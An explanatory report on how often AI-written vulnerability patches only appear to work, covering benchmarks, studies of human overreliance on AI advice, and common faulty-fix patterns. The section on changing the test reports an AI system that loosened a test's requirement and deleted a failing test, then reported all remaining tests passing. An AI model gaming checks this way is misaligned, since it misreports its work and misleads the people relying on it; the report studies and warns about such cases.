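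This rough breakdown of the gap assumes that the 3,067 patches were typical of the full 6,080. Of every 100 patches, 86 block the exploit, but only about 48 remove the vulnerability on every known path. Of those 48, about 20 wrongly change the application's behaviour and 2 add a new vulnerability, which leaves about 26 with neither problem.

The same arithmetic gives an estimated false assurance rate of 44%. Someone who reran the exploit, saw it fail and closed the case would accept 86 patches, and about 38 of them would leave the vulnerability in place. The true rate could be well above or below this, because Trail of Bits counted only about half of the patches, and the figure of 48 patches that fixed the vulnerability comes from the disputed grades.

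A separate test points to a similar number. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates based only on whether a patch blocked the exploit were, on average, 1.83 times as high as rates based on fuller checks of security and of what the code does. If every patch that passed the fuller checks also blocked the exploit, then about 45% of the patches that blocked it were not correct. Unlike the estimate for the 1Password patches, this figure also counts patches that removed the vulnerability but broke something else. A news article, *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026), reports that benchmarks often fail to detect patches that stop a crash without fixing the bug.

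So a vendor can advertise an 86% success rate and a critic can report 26% for largely the same patches without either making up the figure. A buyer needs to ask which checks a patch had to pass.

### Results for other models and vulnerabilities

PatchBench covers 213 tasks in the programming languages C and C++, compared with six in the 1Password study, and is not restricted to complex repairs. It also includes steps to counter memorisation, since about one in four of the agents' fixes reproduced a patch that the model had already seen. Wheeler reports that, with those steps and the fuller checks in place, AI agents repaired roughly half of the vulnerabilities. In these results, which date from September 2026, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 remained unsolved by any agent.

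Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and weaker model that Google released in 2025, did worse. It produced 319 patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs, and 24.8% of them were fully correct. More than half used a fundamentally mistaken repair strategy. Another 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. These patches are the most likely to mislead a developer, because a project's ordinary tests usually check that the program does what its users expect, which an insecure program can do. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available automatic checks, whether or not it is correct. If a developer had relied on ordinary tests alone, both the correct patches and these insecure ones would have been plausible, and about 29% of the plausible patches would have left the program open to attack.

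The failure rate can differ widely from the false assurance rate. About three quarters of the Java patches failed, but the project's own tests would have caught most of those failures. Around half of the 1Password patches left the vulnerability in place, and someone who relied on the supplied exploit to check them would have missed most of those failures.

Checks can also reject fixes that work. *cve bench*, a benchmark that judges patches with hidden security tests, found in May 2026 that five of its tests had been rejecting valid fixes. Correcting them raised the models' success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points. A low score can therefore reflect a strict or faulty test as well as a weak model, and someone has to read the rejected patches to find out which.

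Success rates are also rising quickly. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that, on the same 63 vulnerabilities, the share AI agents patched correctly rose from about 52% with a 2025 model to about 71% with the best setups of early 2026. CyberScoop noted in August that 1Password had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which their developers were promoting as much stronger at security work. Anthropic and OpenAI have released more models since then. The 26% figure is for ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 at their default settings in mid-2026, and it may not hold for current models.

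A team can measure the rate for the model it uses. 1Password released its testing software and all 6,480 patches, and suggests running the software on vulnerabilities the team has already repaired, because the team then knows what a correct fix looks like and how the program should behave afterwards. The team's past vulnerabilities will also be closer in difficulty to its future ones than the six that researchers picked for being hard. If the old fixes are public, though, the model may still have memorised them.

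### How often human fixes fail

The 1Password paper has no human baseline, so it can't show whether experienced programmers would have done better on the same six vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin points out that in both projects where the paper examined a fix by human maintainers, the first fix was defective. One was the official patch for Copy Fail. The other came from the maintainers of the web server freenginx, who replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own. An outside user could exploit the maintainers' patch to crash the server. Both cases came up because something was wrong with them, so they can't show how often human fixes fail, but they show that an official patch is not a reliable standard for judging other fixes.

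Better but older figures exist for fixes written by people. Zhongxian Gu and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, searched the bug records of three open-source Java projects and found that bad fixes, which either failed to remove a bug or created a new one, made up as much as 9% of all bugs. Zuoning Yin and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes to four large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. They found that between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs in released versions were incorrect. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at once and are hard to reproduce. Developers who had never worked on the affected files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

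The 15% to 24% for people and the 54% for AI aren't directly comparable because they measure different stages of the work. The human fixes had already gone through whatever testing and review the projects required, and the developers who wrote them considered the problems solved. The 1Password patches were first drafts that no developer had reviewed or accepted. In the terms used here, the human figures are close to a false assurance rate and the AI figure is a failure rate. The human figures are also likely to be too low, because the researchers could count only the bad fixes that someone eventually noticed. The bugs differed in difficulty too. The human sample mixed easy and hard bugs, while 1Password chose only hard ones, and the 39% for concurrency bugs suggests how much difficulty alone can matter.

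One study compared AI patches with developers' patches for the same bugs, using more than 20,000 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects. Meta's Llama 3.3 introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. This comparison measures the damage added by fixes, so it gives little evidence of how often the original bugs remained. Llama 3.3 also dates from December 2024 and worked alone, without the tools that let current agents run and test their code.

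The formula for the false assurance rate can be used to estimate how many bad patches reviewers would have to catch. Suppose that 53.9% of a batch of AI patches leave the vulnerability in place or add a new one, as in the 1Password study, and that reviewers never reject a good patch. They would have to catch about 72% of the bad patches to lower the share of bad patches among those they accept to 24.4%, the top of the human range, and about 85% to lower it to 14.8%.

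## Why people accept a fix that does not work

Researchers have learned most of what they know about why people accept wrong AI advice from experiments in which they planted errors in an AI's answers and watched what people did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this work, focusing on systems that organisations provide, such as customer-service chatbots and internal help tools.

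The review separates scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision. People can doubt an answer but use it anyway because they are in a hurry. They can also check it and miss the mistake, as when a developer tests a patch only against the supplied exploit.

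According to the review's table, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when participants accept a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it or doubted it but did not check. Some newer experiments record checking as it happens. For example, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logs whether participants open the AI's links or search the internet themselves.

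A bigger limitation is that most of these studies measure whether someone accepts an answer, usually to a quiz question or a reasoning problem. The review's table lists no outcome for whether a problem that someone considered solved later turned out to be unsolved. The experiments can show why a person might believe in a bad fix, but not how long the belief lasts or what harm it does.

### Fluent and friendly wording

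People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants were more likely to judge the easily readable statements true, though the colour had no bearing on their truth. A human adviser who doesn't know enough to answer may hesitate or become vague, but a language model can write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

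A fluent explanation can make people more likely to accept a fix that does not work. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations led people to rate an AI's answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on the answers, whether they were right or wrong. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Braun's API fix, for example, came with a detailed explanation that did not lead him to the real cause.

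Tone may matter too. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. One asked which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot was wrong on half of each person's questions, and the researchers chose its wrong answers from common mistakes in search results. Some participants got a neutral chatbot, while others got a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered further help.

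When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more agreeable in general, without making errors especially persuasive. It also had no detectable effect on how often participants answered correctly or checked. The evidence is thus weaker than Yazan and colleagues suggest when they treat warmth as a hidden cause of overreliance. A 2025 quiz experiment by Pak and colleagues, also in Blanchard and colleagues' table, found that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its hallucinations. Tone is probably a minor influence compared with the content of the answer and what the person already thinks of AI.

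### Checking costs more than asking

Asking an AI takes so little effort that people do it more than they expect to. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), one group predicted they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, while people who did the tasks used it on 47%. For the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Checking an answer takes longer than asking for one, and checking a fix can take longer still, because someone may have to recreate the conditions in which the fault appeared.

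Many people say they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes. Among those who did not, one wrote that they used AI to be quick and "that's an extra step". Others said they did not use it for anything important. These answers are self-reported, and "sometimes" may mean rarely.

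About 11% of the 890 people said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This saves effort and catches absurd answers, but it misses errors that look right, which are the most likely to cause false assurance. An experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows the problem in people's behaviour, using a browser extension to record which pages participants visited. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether participants looked it up.

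Whether participants consulted ordinary websites depended on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 did so on all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to. Every question page had a button that opened a web search, so effort alone can't explain why so many people never checked. The sample may also have contained more people who check than usual, since many people dropped out when asked to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

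Checking did not always help, either. Participants who visited ordinary websites more were no more accurate, perhaps because the planted mistakes were common online. Those who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but participants did not do better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. People who seek a second AI's answer may therefore just be better at this kind of task.

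Some people who become suspicious of an AI's advice go back to the same AI. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people who took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible misinformation. The people who absorbed the most misinformation often copied whole paragraphs and kept returning to the chatbot's text. Some hesitated over a wrong answer and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the answer. Those who absorbed the least read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking the response.

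### A record of right answers

One respondent told Kelley and colleagues, "At first I would check the results of AI," and explained that long use had made them more trusting. This is a sensible response to experience, up to a point. Someone who checks every answer will find an error in about one check in three if the AI is wrong 30% of the time. If it is wrong 2% of the time, they will find one in 50, and the other 49 checks will feel like wasted effort.

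Researchers studied overreliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. "Automation bias" is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without enough scrutiny, and "complacency" is poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system watched for engine faults. Participants missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. They monitored it well when that was their only task. Someone who accepts an AI's fix in the middle of a busy day is closer to the participants who were juggling several tasks.

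It is less clear how quickly a chatbot's record has this effect. Yazan and colleagues found no decline in web checking over their six questions, and no clear effect of whether the chatbot's first answer was right. But six questions are few, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time can't build much of a record for being right. A proper test would need a long run of right answers followed by a wrong one.

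An AI's track record on fixes can be misleading because users count the failures they don't notice as successes. In the earlier example of 100 AI fixes, the user would remember 80 successes, but 10 of those fixes had failed. Each unnoticed failure therefore makes the AI seem more reliable than it is and gives the user a little more reason to skip the next check.

### Confidence that rises without accuracy

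Using an AI can make people surer of an answer without making the answer better. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. They did much better when the AI was accurate than when it was faulty. By the study's standard measure, the gap was about as large as that between getting 70% and 31% of the puzzles right.

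Consulting the AI also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more and people who enjoyed effortful thinking less. Paying people for correct answers and giving feedback on each answer changed overall performance but did not remove the pattern. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film-trivia experiments, payment had little effect. Both teams used questions that people are likely to get wrong, so the effects may differ in size for problems that people know well.

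Overconfidence can persist even when the AI helps. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, that used logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first study, AI assistance raised scores by about 3 points, but participants rated themselves about 4 points above their actual scores. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, but with AI that pattern weakened or disappeared. People can therefore do better with AI and still have a poor idea of which of their answers are right.

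*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) reports a very small survey of 23 people connected to a university campus in Germany, the third round of a multinational pilot. Participants worked on four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. The last problem asked how many units of two products a firm should make to maximise profit. The firm could make 100 units in total, and output of product B could not exceed that of product A by more than 20. Since A earned more per unit, the best plan was to make 100 units of A and none of B, for a profit of 5,000. Many people instead chose 80 of A and 20 of B, which earned 4,600. That plan meets both limits, so anyone who checked only the limits would have accepted it.

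Of those who used ChatGPT on this problem, 93.8% believed the answer was correct, and 80% said they could prove it. One table in the paper reports that 11 of 23 answers (47.8%) were correct, but another reports 13.0%. The paper's headline gap of 80.8 percentage points between believed and actual correctness is based on the 13.0% figure. The 47.8% figure is more credible because it comes with counts and matches the paper's description of the answers. Using it would reduce the gap to 46 points.

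Even the smaller gap compares ChatGPT users' beliefs with the results of everyone who tried the problem. The 93.8% corresponds to 15 people out of 16, but the paper's two figures for ChatGPT use on this problem work out to 12 and 14 people. Huemmer and colleagues describe the work as a pilot and ran no statistical tests. The study shows that people can be confident in an answer that meets every stated condition and is still wrong, but its percentages are not reliable estimates.

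### Studies of programmers

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let 33 of them use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. On most tasks, those with the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, yet they were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to write safer code.

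Codex is now several generations old, and even at the time, studies found different results. *Lost at C*, another experiment published in 2023, by Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues, had 58 students write a program in the language C. Those with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. The two studies used different tasks and languages. Participants in both wrote new code, so neither study shows what happens when someone uses AI to repair a fault.

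*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) tested repairs by 25 programmers, who had up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs. Ten could use the AI model GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 could not use any AI. Everyone had a program prover, a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its written specification for every permitted input. This is a much stricter test than running a few examples.

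The AI group solved fewer tasks and submitted more incorrect solutions, and nobody in it solved the hardest task. Beginners did better with AI than without it, while programmers with at least five years' experience did better without it. The less experienced programmers also sent more prompts, averaging 25 compared with 4.9.

Huang and colleagues watched recordings of the sessions to see what went wrong. Some programmers got stuck in what the paper calls a "hallucination loop". The AI suggested a plausible repair, the prover rejected it, and the programmer kept adjusting the suggestion or asking for another without working out the cause. Others unintentionally misled the AI by telling it the wrong location for the bug, as the misleading prompts did in the 1Password study. In one session the AI's reply contained the correct repair among several irrelevant ones, and the programmer gave up before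 reaching it.

These failures wasted time, but most did not involve false assurance. Participants could see from the prover's output when a fix had failed, and their instructions were to submit their work whether or not it was correct. Perry's participants had no prover and ended up more confident in worse code. The prover may explain the difference, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

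The comparison between the groups has other limitations. Four of the 14 people assigned to use AI did not turn up, while everyone in the other group did. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and the programs were in Eiffel, an uncommon language. Current coding agents can run a prover and revise their own work, which GPT-4o mini could not do in this experiment.

### Which remedies help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of information that might help people spot an AI's errors. They showed 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, and asked whether each was correct. On average, 30% were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in form and detail. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant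 paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

People with the AI explanation were the fastest and accepted the most answers. The last two columns of this table are estimates calculated from the reported acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

| Information shown | Average time per correct judgement | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
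|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three source passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

By this estimate, about 21% of the answers that people accepted with an AI explanation were wrong, compared with 11% with the full article and 9% with the passages. Overall accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 85.7%, with no statistically significant difference between the groups, because people with explanations made up for missing wrong answers by rejecting very few right ones. The three groups were also about equally confident in their judgements.

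The design may have made the explanations especially persuasive. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to treat a one-sided argument as a second opinion. An explanation that gave the case for and against might do less harm. Still, AI tools often present a fix with reasons why it should work, so the one-sided version is realistic to test.

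Source passages worked less well as a compromise when answers were complex. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of information people saw made no detectable difference to their accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the AI explanation were less accurate than those with the full article. People with passages also scored lower than the full-article group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Irons and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. If the result holds up, it is a reason for caution about using passages to check repairs, because a fix often depends on several parts of a system and a few extracted lines may leave out the one that matters.

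Explanations can also help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance in a maze-solving study when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze from scratch. This fits the results for source passages. Information helps when it makes an answer easier to check, which an explanation that merely argues for the answer does not do.

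In a 2024 experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues found that people agreed less with an AI and answered more accurately when its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Such phrases can help people spot errors only if the AI uses them more often when it is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) adjusted an AI's explanations to match the model's internal confidence, which made people better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

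General disclaimers have not worked well. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues, warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. These results are less surprising given that 70% of the people in Kelley and colleagues' survey already thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Those people would learn nothing new from a general disclaimer, and it would not help them identify which answers to doubt.

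The same survey tested people's reactions to possible notices. Respondents disliked vague statements that AI can be wrong and preferred direct reminders to double-check, and some wanted to know how to do it. Kelley and colleagues did not test whether any of the notices changed behaviour. More specific information has done better in experiments. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them find its errors and decide when to rely on it in three kinds of task. For a coding tool, a specific warning might be that its patches often block the known exploit but leave a second path open.

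### The cost of rejecting good advice

Underreliance, or rejecting AI output that is right, gets less attention but also does harm. Someone who rejects a working fix still has the problem, and someone who applies it but doubts it worked keeps working on a problem that is gone. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer. This protected them when the chatbot was wrong but also led them to reject right answers, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. Huang and colleagues cite a field study of around 5,000 developers in which those with AI tools completed 26% more tasks. The figure does not measure how many tasks were done correctly, but it suggests how much people could lose by refusing AI help altogether.

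Some remedies for overreliance push people towards underreliance. Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on 400 people: a disclaimer, highlighting of the words with the lowest model confidence, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the AI.

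General suspicion of this kind does not lower the false assurance rate for fixes. In the earlier example, people accepted 80 fixes, of which 10 had failed, a rate of 12.5%. Suppose a warning makes them reject a fifth of the working fixes and a fifth of the failed ones. They now accept 56 working fixes and 8 failed ones, so the rate is still 12.5%. They have avoided 2 failed fixes but rejected 14 working ones. To lower the rate, they need a check that failed fixes are less likely to pass than working ones.

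## Recognising a fix that only looks effective

Many ineffective fixes fail in one of a few recurring ways, and reading the change can be enough to raise suspicion before testing. The most useful catalogue of these failures comes from Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech that read 630 AI-written patches by hand in early 2026.

### Team Atlanta's review of 630 patches

Ten configurations, made from four coding agents and five models, each tried to repair the same 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects. The agents received the code, the crash log and an input that triggered the crash, and had up to three attempts at each repair. A patch passed the automatic checks if it compiled, passed the project's existing tests and stopped that input from crashing the program. Reviewers read the patches that had passed and found that 145 were wrong, across 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities.

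| Fault in the patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treats the symptom and leaves the root cause | 38 |
| Adds a guard that is incomplete or too weak | 28 |
| Relies on the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Uses the wrong security strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

The counts add up to 155 because some of the 145 patches had more than one fault. Patches in the top row fixed the bug but damaged something else. For example, several agents added a check the program needed but also made the function stop early, so later steps never ran. At least 86 of the patches had a fault in the repair itself.

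Between about 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, depending on the configuration. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge, the US government competition that supplied the crashes, provides the 2025 baseline. Its researchers ran Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 20 of the 53 patches that passed (38%) were wrong. The best agents of 2026 therefore had roughly half that error rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2025 result pools three runs and each 2026 configuration ran only once.

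The competition's organisers also wrote the vulnerabilities deliberately, so the mix of faults may differ from what developers meet in ordinary work. The agents and models date from February 2026, and newer ones may make different mistakes. The counts are therefore most useful as a guide to what to look for. They omit two kinds of ineffective fix found in other research, those that change the test or hide the error and those that seem to work only by coincidence.

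### Suppressing the symptom

Like the code that silenced Braun's error, some patches in Team Atlanta's review acted only on the symptom. When agents had to fix a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that the program has already released), they reset it where the program crashed. The repair belonged in a shared function that should have set the pointer properly, so other code that used the function could still run into the fault. With infinite loops, agents in the 2025 tests often limited the number of repetitions without fixing the reason the loop failed to end.

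The main sign that a fix only looks effective is where the change was made. In 92 of the 300 vulnerabilities studied in *PatchBench*, the developers fixed the code outside the functions listed in the crash's stack trace. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed one of the listed functions in 64% of those 92 cases, and its patches stopped the crash. The developers' own fixes were in the listed functions in roughly two thirds of the 300 cases, so a patch there isn't wrong by itself, but it is suspicious when nobody can explain how the bad value that caused the crash reached that function.

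Changing the wrong part of the program is also the most common mistake in ordinary bug repair. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inspected 812 repairs of Java bugs by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and judged about 590 of them faulty. In 271 of those, the model had changed code that did not cause the bug. About 16% of the faulty repairs passed every test. If all the correct repairs passed too, about 30% of the passing repairs were wrong, which is within Team Atlanta's range. The models in this study had no tools, so they could not run the code.

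The problem may be worse in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined 31 patches by GPT-4o that had stopped a crash. They judged 10 plausibly correct and 14 wrong. The other 7 changed the right functions without properly dealing with the root cause. They counted a patch as wrong if it had little or no similarity to the kernel developers' fix, an imperfect standard because two different repairs can both be right. GPT-4o is also an old model, but Shehada and colleagues point out that the makers of CrashFixer, a much more expensive repair system, had reported a similar share of wrong patches, 52%.

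### Closing one path of several

PatchBench describes a patch that closed only one path to a bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a Ruby instruction passes 15 or more values to a function, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list, but for one type of instruction it used the wrong threshold and left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated a single value as a list and read memory it should not have.

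The developers corrected the threshold. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, which came from replacing part of some text. Replacing part of an array still triggered the fault, because that operation used a different routine. If the first value happened to be a list, it passed the new check and the program continued with the wrong data, so the user would get a wrong answer instead of a crash.

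Incomplete checks of this kind, placed next to the crash, were the most common failure in PatchBench. They accounted for 41 of the 81 patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller evaluation. Cai and colleagues counted 52 partial repairs among the faulty repairs in their study. In one, the developers had changed how the program handled a missing value in two places, but Claude changed only one.

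A fix may only look effective if it mentions one screen, field or function when the program does the same thing elsewhere. Searching the code for similar passages often shows whether the fix missed any. AI systems can do this too. One program in the AI Cyber Challenge repeated the same memory error in five places, and some of the competing systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five, including ones for which they had no example of a crash.

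Fixes for permission faults deserve extra suspicion. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), the study of Gemini 2.0 Flash's Java patches discussed earlier, found that 35% of the patches for these faults kept the program working but left it insecure, compared with 10.3% of all patches.

### A guard that is too weak

A fix can be in the right place but add a check that lets some harmful cases through. Team Atlanta found agents that tried to stop a program from reserving huge amounts of memory by comparing the request with the amount of data remaining. The comparison was sensible, but the agents set the limit so loosely that huge requests were still possible.

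A check can also rely on a number that the attacker controls. In a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, the vulnerability came from trusting the length stated in each packet of data. Many agents wrote patches that still used this stated length, which an attacker could falsify.

Cai and colleagues found 20 repairs with a wrong condition of this general kind, some too strict and some too loose. In one, the developers had widened a condition so that an operation applied in one more situation, but Claude removed the condition, so the operation applied everywhere.

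It is a warning sign if a limit has no explanation or is taken from the input it is supposed to control. Whoever proposes the fix should be able to say where the limit comes from. The most informative values to test are just below and just above the limit.

### Blocking the reported input

Some fixes reject the input that caused trouble but leave the dangerous operation in place, as the character filters for Spring AI did. Team Atlanta saw this in a variant of a vulnerability in the logging software Log4j2, which could be made to look up objects through a Java service called JNDI. Many agents restricted the lookup to certain protocols, but the correct fix was to disable it entirely.

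*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found similar patches in software that acts on a language model's output. Failed repairs checked for particular keywords in model-written database commands, or cleaned up web code in one type of message, but left the rest of the route open to attack. The largest group of failed repairs, between 27.1% and 44.4%, passed the tests of normal behaviour but failed the security tests.

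The sign of a fix that only looks effective is a list of forbidden words, characters or addresses next to a dangerous operation that still runs. *Why LLMs Fail* reports that 95% of the models' patches for faulty input checking compiled but none fixed the vulnerability, which suggests that this area is hard for models.

However, removing an operation can also remove a feature that people need. One agent in PatchBench stopped a crash caused by an overflow in nDPI, a tool that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole section that extracted information about encrypted connections. When a program needs the operation, the right repair may be a short list of permitted inputs. This is usually safer than a list of forbidden inputs because the program refuses anything unforeseen.

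### Changing the test or hiding the error

An AI can also make a failure seem fixed by changing whatever reports it. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) covers 300 runs of a system in which AI agents wrote and repaired tests for a large business application. One test required a value to be exactly 5. On its fourth repair attempt, the system rewrote the test to accept almost any value other than zero. In another case, the system failed several times to repair a test, then deleted the test and reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed.

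Lee documents these as individual cases and doesn't say how often they happened. The system's job was to repair tests, so it had more reason to edit them than a tool asked to repair a program would. Some tests are wrong, as the cve bench developers discovered, and the proper fix is then to correct them. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test requires or to which tests run.

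Hiding the error inside the program has the same effect. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes programs that catch every error, discard it and return a normal-looking result. Suppose a banking page cannot reach its database. If the code treats the failure as an empty result, the customer sees "no transactions" and has no reason to think anything is broken.

Both versions are fairly easy to spot in the list of changes. Fixing a program rarely requires loosening an existing test, and the number of tests should not fall. In the code, a reader can look for handlers that catch all errors, default values that replace missing data, and disabled warnings.

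### Coincidence

Finally, the problem may have gone away by itself or because of some other change. This is most likely when the fault is intermittent or several things changed at once. If an AI tells someone with a bad internet connection to change a setting and restart the router, the restart alone may fix the connection, but the person will remember the setting as the cure and try it first next time. People also tend to ask for help when a problem is at its worst, and an intermittent problem will usually ease after that whatever they do.

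About a third of the kernel bugs that Shehada and colleagues used had triggers that did not work every time. An earlier test system, kGym, ran each trigger on one virtual machine for ten minutes, so a useless patch could pass because the trigger happened not to work. Shehada and colleagues used 26 machines. A repair method that scored 5.38% in the kGym tests scored 1.4% in theirs. They attribute the drop to the unreliable triggers, but they also used a different set of bugs, which may explain part of it.

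Human developers make the same mistake. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* examined flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, in six large Microsoft projects. In several cases, developers said they had fixed a flaky test, but experiments showed that it failed as often as before.

An apparent fix is suspect when the fault was already intermittent, especially if nobody recorded how often it occurred. A fault that occurs in one run out of ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing in the next ten runs, even if nothing has been fixed. Undoing the change can help show whether it worked. The change probably mattered if the fault returns, but if it doesn't, there is still no evidence that the change did anything.

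### A worked example: the enlarged buffer

Team Atlanta reports that agents sometimes responded to an overflow by enlarging the buffer, the block of memory that overflowed, when the real cause was an off-by-one error. The code below adapts an example from the C coding standard of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). The function copies text into an array, then adds a zero to mark its end.

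```c
void copy(char *dest, const char *src, size_t n) {
    size_t i;
    for (i = 0; i < n && src[i] != '\0'; i++)
        dest[i] = src[i];
    dest[i] = '\0';
}

char name[8];
copy(name, input, sizeof name);
```

The array `name` has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. If the input is "Samantha", the loop fills all eight, and the last line of the function writes the zero into slot 8, which lies outside the array. Suppose that an AI tool reads the crash report and proposes a larger array:

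```c
char name[16];    /* was 8 */
```

The correct fix leaves the array alone and stops the loop one step earlier, which keeps a slot free for the zero:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n - 1 && src[i] != '\0'; i++)    /* was i < n */
```

"Samantha" no longer overflows with either change, so you can't tell the changes apart by repeating the reported failure. Enlarging the array only moved the error from 8 letters to 16, because `sizeof name` passes the array's size to the function and the loop's limit grew with it.

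| Input | Original code | Larger array | Corrected loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of 7 letters | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Name of 8 letters (reported) | Overflows | Safe | Safe |
| Name of 15 letters | Overflows | Safe | Safe |
| Name of 16 letters or more | Overflows | Overflows | Safe |
| City of 8 letters, copied into its own 8-slot array | Overflows | Overflows | Safe |

A tester who tried names of 9, 10 and 12 letters would see all three work but still not know which fix was in place. Only a name that fills the new array, or text copied into a different array, can expose the error. Even then the program may not crash, because the extra zero can land in memory that nothing else is using, so the tester should run the program with a tool that reports writes outside an array.

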